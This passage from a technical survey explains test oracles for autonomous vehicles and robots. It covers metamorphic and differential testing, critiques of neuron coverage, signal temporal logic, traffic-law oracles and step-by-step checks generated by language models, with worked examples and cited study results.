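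- **Language models** can write relations from documents. Yifan Zhang had ChatGPT do so for systems that range from a sine function to automated parking. *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (2026) uses one model to draft relations from the specification of a simulated physical system and a stronger one to correct them, but the results can still differ from one attempt to the next.

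Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran the most complete test of the second method on driving, in *AutoMT*. They gave language models 38 traffic rules from Germany and 72 from California. From a rule about red lights, for example, the models derived the relation that a car approaching a junction should slow down when the tester adds a red light. Other models then chose a suitable recorded drive, edited the new object or weather into an image, and turned the image into a short video.

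Three experts rated whether the relations matched the rules, and over 93% of their ratings were positive. One exception was a relation that required a car to slow down at a new 50 km/h sign, which is wrong if the car is already driving at 40 km/h. *AutoMT* therefore uses this relation only on drives above the limit.

The tool's valid tests contained 46 different changes, against 9 for a human-written set of relations. It also found more violations in all six driving networks, at rates of 9% to 28% against 5% to 16% for the human-written set. This is good evidence that experts no longer have to write relations one by one, but weaker evidence about faults in the networks. Fewer than half of the generated tests passed the tool's checks, mostly because the image editing failed. When licensed drivers judged a sample of the valid tests, they agreed with the verdict in only 66% of cases.

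Testers may have to choose which of the many available relations to run, especially for programs that train models, where each follow-up test can mean days of retraining. Srinivasan and Kanewala (2022), in *Data Diversity based Metamorphic Relation Prioritization*, start with the relations that change the training data most. In their experiments on four machine-learning programs, this cut the time needed to find a fault by up to 29% compared with a random order.

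Violations could also guide the choice of tests. If the braking car stops detecting a pedestrian in light rain, the next tests could slightly vary the rain and the pedestrian's distance. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) notes that testers of driving systems still seldom use violations this way and mostly use metamorphic relations as a separate check.

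## Comparing independent versions

Metamorphic testing compares two runs of the same system, so the tester has to find a relation between the runs. Differential testing instead gives the same input to two systems that do the same task and checks whether they agree. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) explains that similar implementations should produce identical or similar outputs, so a difference is a reason to look for a fault. The second system is a pseudo-oracle, and back-to-back testing of a controller's code against its model works the same way.

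### What can serve as the second version

| Second version | What a disagreement can reveal | For the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| Another network | A mistake that only one network makes | A pedestrian detector from another supplier |
| The previous release | A change that came with the update | Last month's detector |
| A slower classical algorithm | An error in a fast approximation | A braking time calculated from exact positions |
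| Another sensor | Something the camera or its detector missed | A laser scanner that registers an obstacle 30 m ahead |
| The same network, compressed or on other hardware | An error in conversion or rounding | The detector on the developers' computer and on the car's chip |

The ACAS Xu lookup tables are an example of a slower (or at least larger) classical version. For the last row, Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe CRADLE, which compares the software frameworks that run neural networks. Using 30 networks and 11 datasets, it found several bugs and more than 100 inconsistencies among three frameworks.

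The more two versions have in common, the easier it is to explain a disagreement. If the same network gives different answers on two chips, the cause is probably the conversion or the rounding. Networks from two suppliers can disagree for many reasons, but comparing them can also expose a design fault that a copy would repeat.

Before comparing sensors, the tester has to correct for differences in their input. For example, if the laser scan is 0.05 seconds older than the camera frame, a car travelling at 14 m/s has moved 0.7 m in between.

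### DeepXplore

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) brought differential testing to neural networks. Good networks agree on most ordinary images, so the tool alters images until the networks disagree. It needs starting images on which all the networks agree, but no labels.

Let $F_k(x)[c]$ be the probability that network $k$ gives to answer $c$ for image $x$, where $c$ is the answer on which the networks agreed. DeepXplore picks one network $j$ at random and changes the image to increase

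$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] + \lambda_2 f_n(x).$$

The first two terms favor images for which network $j$ no longer gives the shared answer but the other networks still do. In the last term, $f_n(x)$ is the output of a neuron $n$ that no earlier test has activated. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the relative weights of the terms.

Suppose three networks give probabilities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 that an image shows a pedestrian, and DeepXplore picks the third. With $\lambda_1 = 1$ and the neuron term left out, the score is 0.90 + 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.95. If a darker version of the image gives 0.88, 0.81 and 0.40, the score rises to 1.29, and the third network no longer detects a pedestrian.

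The search works by gradient ascent:

1. It calculates how the score would respond to a small change in each pixel. This is the gradient, and calculating it requires access to the inside of the networks. Training uses a similar calculation but changes the network and leaves the image alone.
2. It adjusts the gradient so that the image stays realistic.
3. It adds a multiple of the adjusted gradient to the image.
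4. It repeats these steps until network $j$ disagrees with the others.

For images, Pei and colleagues allowed the search to make every pixel lighter or darker by the same amount, alter one small rectangle as if something covered part of the lens, or add several tiny dark patches that imitate dirt.

DeepXplore tested 15 networks, three for each of five datasets: handwritten digits, general photographs, driving images, PDF files and Android apps. On average, it took less than a second on a laptop to find a disagreement. For the three driving networks, it found 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 disagreements from 2,000 starting images by changing only the brightness. One network correctly steered left on the original image, but steered right, towards a guardrail, when the image was slightly darker.

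These counts are weak evidence of how often the networks would fail on a road, because the search deliberately sought the brightness at which their outputs differ. The networks also only calculated steering angles for still images, so no car could correct its course in the next frame.

Pei and colleagues consider it unlikely that every network makes the same mistake, since developers mostly build and train their networks independently. Their own three driving networks are not a good example of such independence, because all three are variants of one Nvidia design and were trained on the same Udacity dataset, which has 101,396 training images.

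A supplier may also refuse to give testers access to a network's internals. *DiffGAN*, a tool by Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), needs only the network's outputs. It searches the images a generative model can produce, favouring those that make two networks disagree and that are unlike the images already found. On eight pairs of image classifiers, it found about four times as many disagreements as an earlier tool in the same time.

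### Doubts about neuron coverage

The last term in DeepXplore's objective is meant to raise neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. Pei and colleagues introduced it by analogy with code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. Code coverage is of little use for neural networks. In their experiments, ten random images executed every line of code but activated at most 34% of the neurons.

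Later studies have mostly found that neuron coverage is a poor guide to finding faults. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks, including two of DeepXplore's driving networks. They counted a defect when a small change to an image misled the network. Of 64 results, only 2 showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and defects found, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

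*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers the explanation that the search for misleading images probably found the faults that earlier work had credited to coverage. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several newer coverage measures with the number of faults found and concluded that these measures are not good indicators of that number either.

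A 2023 attempt to repair neuron coverage, called Neural Coverage, uses the spread of the neurons' outputs instead of a threshold. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that extra tests can lower the score. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100, but adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. The measure's developers suggest ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In this example, the score ends at 62.5 if the milder pair comes first and at 100 if it comes last. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%.

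This criticism doesn't apply to the other half of DeepXplore, the search for disagreement, which a tester can run alone by setting $\lambda_2$ to zero. When Pei and colleagues did this with handwritten digits, coverage fell by just over one percentage point and the search found more disagreements (871 instead of 776 in one experiment). They still preferred to include coverage because it made the images more diverse. But they measured diversity as the distance between each altered image and its original, which shows how much each image changed, not how much the images differed from one another.

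### Finding out which version is wrong

If only one answer can be right, a disagreement between versions shows that at least one is wrong, but it doesn't show which. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker, 2022) lists this among the main problems of differential testing. If two detectors disagree on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a frame contains a pedestrian, exactly one is wrong, but both can be wrong if they disagree about where the pedestrian is.

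Suppose a new detector answers the yes-or-no question wrongly in 1% of frames and the old one in 3%, independently of each other. In an hour of driving, or 36,000 frames, they disagree in about

$$36{,}000 \times (0.01 \times 0.97 + 0.03 \times 0.99) \approx 1{,}418$$

frames. The new detector is wrong in only 349 of these, so a tester who always blamed the new version would be mistaken three times out of four.

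Human reviewers decide which detector is right in each frame. One of the detectors has already drawn a box in each of these frames, so reviewers only have to say whether the box contains a pedestrian. At the 38 seconds per box measured in the 2025 KITTI study, reviewing the 1,418 frames takes about 15 hours, compared with 820 hours to label every frame. The review does not cover frames in which both detectors are wrong. There would be about 11 of these if the detectors' errors were independent, and more if the detectors share weaknesses.

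**A majority vote** requires at least three versions. Pei and colleagues used one to label altered images of digits automatically, and retraining on 100 such images improved accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points more than other ways of choosing images. If three detectors each have an error rate of $p$ and err independently, the one that is outvoted is wrong with probability

$$\frac{3p(1-p)^2}{3p(1-p)^2 + 3p^2(1-p)} = 1-p.$$

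With an error rate $p$ of 3%, the vote correctly identifies the faulty detector 97% of the time. But $p$ has to be the error rate on the images used in the test. It could be 40% on images that a search has altered to cause errors, and the vote would then be right only 60% of the time.

DeepXplore's verdicts are more believable than those based only on disagreement between networks. All the networks agreed on the original image, and a slight change in brightness should not change the answer, so the network that changed its answer also violated a metamorphic relation.

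When one version is a trusted reference, testers can presume that the other is wrong if the two disagree. The ACAS Xu tables can serve as this reference. The previous release of a detector deserves less trust, since developers usually replace it because they want different outputs.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest training another model to predict which of two networks is more likely to be right about a given image. This model was more accurate when trained on their generated images than on the earlier tool's images. Because it is also a learned model, its predictions still need to be checked.

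### Controllers that differ and are both right

Two controllers can act differently in the same situation and both be right, so testers can compare outcomes instead of commands. One simple outcome is the smallest gap between the car and any other road user during the run. If the old release of the braking car starts full braking after 0.5 seconds and the new one after 1.0, this gap falls from 9.2 m to 2.3 m. Neither run is a failure, but an engineer would probably want to know that the update shortened the gap by 6.9 m.

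The tester still has to consider the gap alongside other outcomes, such as travel time, and decide how large a difference must be to matter. A smaller gap may be an improvement if the car used to stop 40 m short of every pedestrian.

### Comparing how far two versions break a relation

A metamorphic relation can show whether a difference between versions is for the better or the worse, which comparison alone cannot. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, combine differential and metamorphic testing in a tool called CoCoMagic, which runs two versions of a driving system in the same pair of scenarios and compares how far each violates the relation.

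Let $s$ be a scenario, $q$ a change to it, and $E$ the extent of the violation, which is negative if the system satisfies the relation with room to spare. The search looks for large values of

$$\text{Diff}(s,q) = \left| \max(E_{new}, 0) - \max(E_{old}, 0) \right|.$$

For example, a relation might require the car to drive at least 1 m/s slower when the tester adds a pedestrian. If the old version slows by 3 m/s, $E_{old}$ is −2, which counts as zero. If the new version slows by only 0.2 m/s, $E_{new}$ is 0.8, and the difference is also 0.8. The difference would be the same if the old version slowed by 2 m/s, because the formula excludes changes in behaviour that satisfy the relation. It also excludes old faults that the update left unchanged.

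CoCoMagic evolves the scenarios and the changes as two separate populations:

1. It starts with five scenarios, which specify things like weather, vehicles and pedestrians, and five changes, such as adding a pedestrian or turning sunshine into rain.
2. It combines scenarios with changes, runs both versions in the simulator and calculates the difference for each pair.
3. Each scenario receives the score of its best pairing, and so does each change.
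4. If a pair is too unlike the scenes that the system met in earlier simulated drives, the score shrinks exponentially. A pair that exceeds the permitted distance by 0.1 keeps about half its score.
5. It stores three scenarios and three changes, chosen for high scores and variety, and breeds new ones by recombination and random alteration. The search stops after about 500 evaluations.

The tests used InterFuser, a driving system that combines cameras and LiDAR, in the CARLA simulator. The old version was the original release, and the new version was the same model retrained on additional data. Of the 11 relations, five require the car to slow down, for instance at night or in rain, and six require its steering to stay the same.

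In one test, the tool added rain and a pedestrian on a crossing. The original version stopped at a safe distance, but the retrained version kept its speed and passed close to the pedestrian.

Since no earlier tool searched for such differences, Yousefizadeh and colleagues compared theirs with random search and with an ordinary genetic algorithm that evolves scenarios and changes together. Each method ran ten times. These are the results for the relations on speed:

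| | CoCoMagic | Genetic algorithm | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference in violation | 1.55 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| Highest value | 3.80 | 1.95 | 2.35 |
| Average running time | 7.44 hours | 8.99 hours | 8.91 hours |

CoCoMagic scored 126% higher than the genetic algorithm and 169% higher than random search on a measure that rewards finding many distinct cases early. The genetic algorithm did slightly better when the cases had to be very unlike one another and mild differences between the versions were enough to count. Splitting the search in two seems to help, but the evidence comes from one update to one driving system.

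Starting from recorded scenes and penalising distance from them made the tests more realistic, bringing them about 47% closer to those scenes, but it also reduced the average difference from 1.41 to 0.91.

To allow for variation between simulated runs, CoCoMagic repeated promising tests and used the median of three results. Of the 412 differences that first exceeded the threshold, 53 (12.9%) disappeared on repetition. The rest were reproducible but are not necessarily faults.

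The tool also summarises its findings in at most 30 rules. According to one, the update made the car perform worse when it was moving slowly with a pedestrian very close on its left. Another links the update to an improvement when the car drives slowly in the dark. Four industry experts gave the rules an average of 4.0 out of 5 for clarity and 3.8 for usefulness. The rules' predictions were off by 0.71 on average, which is large compared with a typical difference of 1.55, so the rules are better as hints about where to test next than as explanations.

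### What got worse in an update

Advocates of differential testing stress that it needs neither labels nor a specification. A tester can see that two pedestrian detectors disagree without defining what counts as a pedestrian. The usual objection is that the tester needs a second system, which can take a long time to train. Pei and colleagues mention a large image network that takes up to seven days to train on one graphics processor.

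When a component is updated, the old release already provides a second system, and comparing it with the new one can show engineers what the update changed. Average accuracy can hide new failures. If an update reduces a detector's misses from 300 to 250 in 10,000 frames, it may have fixed 150 misses and introduced 100 new ones. Comparing the releases finds the frames where they differ, and a reviewer can then separate the 100 new misses from the 150 repairs. Yousefizadeh and colleagues add that testing one version alone can't show whether a failure is new or long-standing, which makes it harder to decide what to fix first.

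Small updates are harder to test by comparing versions. Pei and colleagues trained pairs of digit classifiers that differed only in how many of 60,000 training images they used. When the two classifiers differed by 10,000 images, DeepXplore needed 257 steps on average to find a disagreement. It needed 616 when they differed by 100 images, and found no disagreement within 1,000 steps when they differed by one.

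## Checking stated properties of a run

A tester can judge a single run by writing down what must always happen and what must never happen, such as "The car never comes within 2 m of the pedestrian." Many ways of braking satisfy this property, so the tester doesn't have to pick one as correct. A tester who compares two systems, or two runs of one system, has to interpret any difference between them.

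### Properties of programs and of signals

Programmers call this approach property-based testing. Its best-known tool is QuickCheck, which Claessen and Hughes presented in 2000 for the programming language Haskell. *Testing by Dualization* (2022) defines a property as a condition on a program's behaviour that a computer can evaluate as true or false. *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* (2014) explains that QuickCheck generates random inputs and evaluates the property for each until it finds a counterexample or reaches a limit. The default limit is 100 tests.

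*From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019) gives an example from a similar tool in Isabelle, a program for checking mathematical proofs. The stated property is that joining two lists and then reversing the result gives the same list as reversing each one and then joining them. The tool finds a counterexample with one element in each list. Joining [1] and [2] and then reversing gives [2, 1], but reversing each list and then joining gives [1, 2]. Here the program is right and the property is wrong, but a counterexample by itself shows only that the two disagree.

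Many properties apply only under a precondition, and QuickCheck discards inputs that don't meet it. According to *QuickerCheck* (2024), QuickCheck continues until 100 tests have met the precondition. If one random street scene in 50 has a pedestrian within 20 m of the car, testing a property about nearby pedestrians takes about 5,000 scenes. Programmers therefore often write generators that produce mostly inputs that meet the precondition.

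Engineers who check requirements on physical signals also generate inputs and look for a run that breaks a stated condition. But their runs last for seconds or minutes, so the condition has to specify when something must happen as well as what. Simulated runs can be slow, so thousands of random attempts can take a long time. It therefore helps to know how close each run came to failing.

### Signal temporal logic

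Signal temporal logic is a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time. If $d(t)$ is the gap between the car and the pedestrian in metres, the requirement that the gap is always at least 2 m becomes

$$G\,(d(t) \ge 2),$$

where $G$ means "always". The language also has $F$ for "eventually" and $U$ for "until", and each can carry a time interval.

The robustness value of a run is a number that shows by how much the run satisfies or violates the condition. For $d(t) \ge 2$ at a single moment, it is $d(t) - 2$. For "always", it is the smallest of these values over the whole run. Suppose a simulator samples the gap four times:

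| Sample | Gap (m) | Gap minus 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 1.1 |

The run passes by 0.6 m, which is its robustness value. If the third gap had been 1.7 m, the value would have been −0.3 m and the run would have failed. The gap has to come from the simulator or a separate sensor, since a detector that misses the pedestrian reports no gap.

Dreossi and colleagues give the rules for longer formulas. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller value, and "or" takes the larger. "Eventually" takes the largest value in its time interval.

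With these rules, a tester can add a timed condition: once a pedestrian is within 20 m, braking starts within 0.5 seconds. Let $b(t)$ be the car's deceleration in m/s², and count braking as started when it reaches 1 m/s². The condition is

$$G\big(d(t) \le 20 \;\rightarrow\; F_{[0,\,0.5]}\,(b(t) \ge 1)\big).$$

"If A, then B" means the same as "not A, or B". The value at each moment is therefore the larger of $d(t) - 20$ and the highest value of $b - 1$ in the next half second. If the pedestrian is 18 m away and the deceleration reaches only 0.4 m/s² in that time, the value is the larger of −2 and −0.6, which is −0.6, a violation.

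If nobody comes within 20 m, $d(t) - 20$ is always positive and the run passes whatever the brakes do. QuickCheck would discard such a test, but signal temporal logic counts it as a success. Testers should therefore also report how many runs had a pedestrian within 20 m.

A graded verdict is more useful than a plain pass or fail. Runs with values of 0.6 and 6 both pass, but an engineer would look more closely at the first. The size of the value can mislead, however. In the timed condition it mixes metres with m/s², so it depends on the choice of units. Taking the smallest value also ignores duration, so a gap of 1.9 m scores −0.1 whether it lasts a tenth of a second or ten seconds.

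### Searching for a violation

Falsification is the search for inputs that make the robustness value negative. In the earlier braking example, delays of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.1 seconds left gaps of 9.2, 2.3 and 0.9 m. For a required gap of 2 m, the robustness values are 7.2, 0.3 and −1.1. A true-or-false verdict would be the same for the first two runs, but the search program can use the drop in robustness between them to move toward longer delays, which bring the car closer to failure.

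A learned detector makes this search much harder, because its inputs include every image the camera could take. Dreossi and colleagues reduce the problem by temporarily replacing the detector:

1. They assume a detector that is always right, and find the starting speeds and distances from which the car satisfies the property.
2. They repeat this with a detector that is always wrong.
3. They keep the starting conditions that are safe with the perfect detector and unsafe with the wrong one. These are the conditions in which the detector's mistakes can matter.
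4. For these conditions, they look for images that the real detector gets wrong. They vary only the obstacle's sideways position, its distance and the brightness of the picture.
5. They run the whole system with the real detector on the images they found.

Their main test used a simulated car that approached a stationary one at up to 40 mph from up to 60 m away. Radar measured distances up to 30 m, so the camera mattered only beyond that. The property was that the distance always stays above zero. These are the results for six candidate failures with AlexNet, a well-known image classifier:

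| Starting speed (mph) | Starting distance (m) | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | −24.60 |
| 27 | 45 | −23.86 |
| 31 | 56 | −24.38 |
| 28 | 50 | 9.93 |
| 24 | 35 | 7.40 |
| 25 | 45 | 7.67 |

Three of the six candidates were real violations, and in the other three the car avoided the collision. Dreossi and colleagues moved the obstacle sideways in the second picture so that AlexNet would recognise it. At the same speed and distance, the value rose from −23.86 to 9.09. This is good evidence that the classifier's mistake caused the collision.

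In another test, a car in Udacity's simulator had to brake for cows. Its network classified 95% of the validation images correctly, but most of the misclassified images that the search found led to a collision.

A search that finds no failure does not prove that the system is safe, and Dreossi and colleagues say that nobody can expect such a proof for systems this complex. In their main test, the search for misleading pictures covered only one desert road and three kinds of variation, so it could not find a failure caused by rain, for example.

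### Properties of perception

Signal temporal logic can describe a property of the whole vehicle, such as its gap to a pedestrian, but it cannot directly describe a detector's output, which is a list of objects that changes from frame to frame. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) therefore developed Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*. This logic can refer to individual objects, their classes and the overlap between their bounding boxes, and compare these across frames.

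They cite the fatal Uber crash in Tempe as a reason for such a language. The car's sensors had detected the pedestrian, but its software did not settle on one class for her, so it could not predict her path. Among the properties they formalise are these:

- A new object receives a class within one second and then keeps it until it disappears.
- A new object is still present in the next two frames, if those frames fall within one second.
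- If an object detected with high confidence vanishes away from the edges of the image, another object must be hiding it.

None of these properties requires a label. Hekmatnejad and colleagues checked them on the output of the SqueezeDet detector for six KITTI frames, which cover 0.2 seconds. One object changed from cyclist to pedestrian in the third frame and back to cyclist in the fourth, which violates the first property. If it was the same object throughout, at least one of these classes must be wrong. But the check relies on identity numbers to link objects between frames, and some of those numbers were wrong in this example. A violation can therefore come from the linking rather than the detector.

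The properties can also be too strict. If a detector has a 10% chance of missing an object in each frame, independently of other frames, it will miss $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$ of new objects in at least one of the next two frames. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest relaxing a rule about classes to require, for example, four correct frames out of five. A rule like this for detection would still reject about 8% of objects.

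A detector that never reports anything satisfies all three properties, because they apply only to objects it has found. Another property partly solves this by requiring that a car driving towards the test vehicle was already present in the previous frame. In nuScenes data, checking this property revealed a car that was unlabelled one frame earlier, when the laser scanner had recorded no points on it.

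Hekmatnejad and colleagues also used the property about hidden objects to check KITTI's "largely occluded" labels, and found inconsistencies in 17 of 21 recordings. In one recording of 390 images, the check took less than two seconds and flagged three frames.

Similar languages can find relevant situations in recorded data. *Querying Perception Streams with Spatial Regular Expressions* (2024) describes a search for traffic signs that a vehicle or pedestrian covers within 200 frames. A tester could use such a search to find the recordings in which a property about hidden objects applies.

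### Traffic laws as test oracles

Traffic laws already provide a long list of properties for the vehicle as a whole. In *LawBreaker*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) translated Chinese traffic regulations into a language based on signal temporal logic. They argue that most earlier tools checked only whether a car reached its destination without a collision, so a car that ran every red light could pass.

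Researchers could formalise 57 of 60 rules that constrain a car's behaviour. One of the other three, which tells drivers to obey ferry staff, was too vague. They could test only 24 rules, mainly because the simulator's maps lacked features such as railway crossings.

Translating a traffic law into a formal property takes judgement. The regulation on yellow lights says that cars that have crossed the stop line can continue. Sun and colleagues formalise this as a requirement that a car at the line must be moving at more than 0.5 km/h within two time steps, and that a car with room to stop must slow to below 0.5 km/h within three. These numbers are not in the law, and users can change them. The formal rule also requires a car to continue where the law only permits it, so a car that hesitates at the line violates the rule but not clearly the law.

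The search program identifies the different ways to violate each rule, 82 in total, and looks for a test that produces each one. For example, a car can violate the yellow-light rule by hesitating on the line or by rushing through when it had room to stop. As in falsification, robustness values guide the search.

Sun and colleagues tested versions 5.0 and 6.0 of Baidu's Apollo and found violations of 14 of the 24 rules. In addition, 173 of the tests ended in accidents. In one test, Apollo hesitated at a yellow light and then crossed on red. In others, it drove fast in heavy rain or fog. Version 6.0, which uses deep learning to make decisions, drove more aggressively and caused more accidents than version 5.0 (96 versus 77).

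The richer list of properties seems to matter more than the guided search. In three scenarios, each run with both versions of Apollo, guided search found on average only 0.75 to 4.75 more of the 82 violations than random tests did. The results cover Apollo's decisions but not its perception, because Sun and colleagues followed Baidu's recommendation and gave the software the true positions of obstacles.

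A short list of checks can also find many faults. Kim, Han and colleagues (*SafePlanner*, 2026) tested Apollo's planning software with three checks: collision, immobility and failure to complete the trip. In 20,635 tests, they found 520 cases of hazardous behaviour and traced them to 15 causes. When they patched four of the causes, the resulting problems disappeared, which suggests that these were real faults. But a car that ran a red light on an empty road would pass all three checks.

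### Where the objects end up

Tests of robot arms usually rely on a symbolic end-state oracle, which checks whether the objects in the simulator end up where the instruction required. For the instruction to put a black bowl in the bottom drawer of a cabinet and close the drawer, the oracle in the LIBERO benchmark checks that the bowl is in the bottom drawer and that the drawer is closed.

Checking only the final state works for any path the arm takes, but it ignores what happened on the way. If the robot drops the bowl beside the drawer and closing the drawer pushes it in, the test counts as a success. Valle and colleagues report that in many successful runs of an earlier study, the robot dropped an object next to a cabinet door, and closing the door pushed it inside.

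The end-state oracle also does little to help diagnose failures. It returns "failed" both for a robot that can't open a fridge and for one that drops the bottle on the way there.

### Step-by-step checks written by language models

*MANGO* addresses both problems by dividing the instruction into steps and checking each one. To store a bottle in the fridge, the robot has to open the fridge and pick up the bottle, in either order. It then has to place the bottle inside, and finally close the door. Writing such checks by hand for every instruction would take a lot of work, so Valle and colleagues use AI models in three stages:

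1. From a set of example instructions, the models build a library of basic tasks, such as "pick up" and "place".
2. For each basic task, they write a check that uses the simulator's own functions. The check for "pick up" might require that the object is raised and touching the gripper.
3. For each new instruction, they select the basic tasks, put them in order and fill in the names of the objects.

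At every stage, one model generates a draft, one or more others check it for particular kinds of error, and a judge accepts the draft or sends it back with corrections. In the last stage, an ordinary program also tests whether the finished oracle runs. The number of rounds is limited, so the system can stop before it has corrected every error.

Valle and colleagues tested *MANGO* on LIBERO_10, which has ten multi-step household tasks, and on 24 humanoid-robot tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark. They compared its verdicts with those of the existing end-state oracles and watched videos of failed runs to check whether it had identified the first step that went wrong.

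| | LIBERO_10 | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|
| Generated oracles that ran in the simulator | 79% | 93% |
| The same, with a single model per stage and no review | 11% | 1% |
| Runs with the same verdict as the end-state oracle | 782 of 790 | 1,769 of 2,024 |
| First failed step identified correctly | 96 of 96 | 70% of 240 |

Almost none of the oracles ran without the review process. Removing the library of basic tasks raised the share that ran on LIBERO_10 to 99%, but most of those oracles skipped the intermediate steps and checked mainly the final result, which is easier to write a check for.

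In 158 RoboCasa runs, *MANGO*'s step-by-step checks reported a failure where the end-state oracle reported a success. Errors in the generated checks, such as wrongly filled-in parameters, explain 85 of these disagreements, and simulator faults explain another 38. For one group of tasks, Valle and colleagues describe real mistakes that the end-state oracle missed, such as a closing door pushing a bottle into a cabinet. They put this group at 48 runs, but their results for the individual tasks add up to only 25. *MANGO* therefore finds the failures it was designed to find, but its own errors were more common on this benchmark.

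In the other 97 disagreements, *MANGO* reported a success and the end-state oracle a failure. About half came from a single task, in which the object sometimes bounced out of its container after the robot had placed it there. Valle and colleagues attribute the bouncing to unrealistic physics in the simulator and consider *MANGO*'s verdict correct. I am less sure, because the instruction was presumably meant to leave the object in the container. A step-by-step oracle that checks only the temporal-logic property "eventually inside", rather than "eventually inside and always inside from then on", will accept a run in which the object falls out again, whatever the cause.

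The checks also depend on the simulator's functions. One counted objects still on the table as lifted because it measured their height from the floor. Before Valle and colleagues corrected this function and one other, *MANGO* identified the right step in only about half of the failed runs.

### An incomplete list with chosen thresholds

A run can satisfy every listed property and still be bad if it violates one that nobody thought to list. *MANGO* does not check whether the arm moved smoothly or bumped into something unless someone adds those requirements.

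People also choose the properties and their thresholds, sometimes mainly by custom. In *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics*, Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026) list four common measures for driving tests: time to collision, number of collisions, departures from the lane and violations of the safe following distance. For their study of lane keeping, they used departures from the lane because it is widely used and their dataset already applied it. Using a common measure makes studies easier to compare, but it isn't evidence that the measure captures safe driving.

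A threshold that looks sensible can be wrong. The timed condition above gives the car half a second to start braking once the pedestrian is within 20 m. At 13.9 m/s, the car covers 6.95 m in that time, which leaves 13.05 m. It needs 13.8 m to stop, so a car that uses the full half second satisfies the condition but hits the pedestrian at about 3.2 m/s. The threshold would have to be about 23 m for the car to stop 2 m short. This run violates the requirement of a 2 m gap, but a tester who had written only the timed condition would accept it.

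A list of stated properties at least shows what the tester checked. A reader can see the 20 m threshold in the formula, work out that it is too short at this speed, change it, and apply the new formula to recorded runs without driving them again. This is much harder when the verdict comes from a person watching a video or from a neural network, since those verdicts don't require a stated threshold.

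I find this reply convincing about thresholds but less convincing about missing properties. A reader can correct a stated number, but has to notice that a requirement is absent. Often someone notices only after a failure. Hekmatnejad and colleagues' requirement that an object keep its class is easy to write down, but they justify it with the example of an earlier fatal crash.

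## When a reported violation is a real fault

*Metamorphic Model-Based Testing of Autonomous Systems* (Lindvall, Porter and colleagues, 2017) reports the drone experiment described earlier, in which the drone should have landed equally well after the scene was rotated. The researchers rotated everything except the sun, and a shadow on the landing pad caused trouble.

The violation was technically a false alarm, because only one of the two scenes had a shadow on the pad and so the relation didn't apply. It still revealed a real fault, since real landing pads have shadows and a drone has to handle them. The researchers fixed the fault with a vision sensor that was less sensitive to changes in light.

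To judge a reported violation, a tester therefore has to check whether the test did what the oracle assumes and whether the behaviour would be unacceptable in a situation the system could really encounter. The drone test failed the first check and still exposed a fault, but most tests that fail it probably do not expose one.

### What false alarms do to a list of failures

Suppose the braking car's developers run 10,000 tests and the car fails in 50 of them (0.5%). Their oracle catches 90% of the real failures and raises a false alarm on 3% of the other tests. It therefore reports 45 real failures and about 299 false ones (3% of 9,950), so only 13% of its reports are real. If an engineer needs ten minutes to diagnose each report, diagnosing them all takes about 57 hours, including 50 spent on false alarms.

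In general, if a share $f$ of tests really fail, the oracle catches a share $r$ of those, and it raises false alarms on a share $a$ of the rest, then the share of reports that are real is

$$\frac{fr}{fr + (1-f)a}.$$

Catching every failure would raise the share of reported violations that are real faults only from 13% to 14%. For half of the reports to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 3% to about 0.45%.

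The result also depends on how the tests were chosen. If a search has found difficult situations and the car really fails in 20% of the tests, the same oracle reports 1,800 real failures and 240 false ones, so 88% of the failures it reports are real.

In *Metamorphic Fuzz Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, an early study of driving software, Han and Zhou (2020) tested Baidu's Apollo in two stages. They first generated unrealistic scenes in which obstacles suddenly appeared and disappeared, then used metamorphic relations to separate genuine failures from false alarms. For the braking car, if the car hits a pedestrian who appears 10 m ahead, the tester could repeat the run with the pedestrian appearing at 30 m. If the car still hits him, it has a fault.

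Han and Zhou recorded a genuine failure rate of 3.7%, and Baidu's team confirmed some of the failures. Han and Zhou don't state in their abstract whether the rate is a share of all tests or of the failures from the first stage. If it is the latter, about 26 of every 27 first-stage failures were false alarms.

### Altered images that change the right answer

Many test generators alter an image with a known label until the network's predicted label changes, on the assumption that the correct one stays the same. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) checked this assumption for five generators by asking 220 crowd workers what the images showed, if anything. Two workers judged each image.

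One of the three datasets contains photographs of house numbers. Each generator started from images of the digit 5 and produced 100 images that the network no longer classified as a 5. The counts below are calculated from the study's percentages. The last column is an upper limit, because the two judges could agree that an image showed a digit but disagree about which one.

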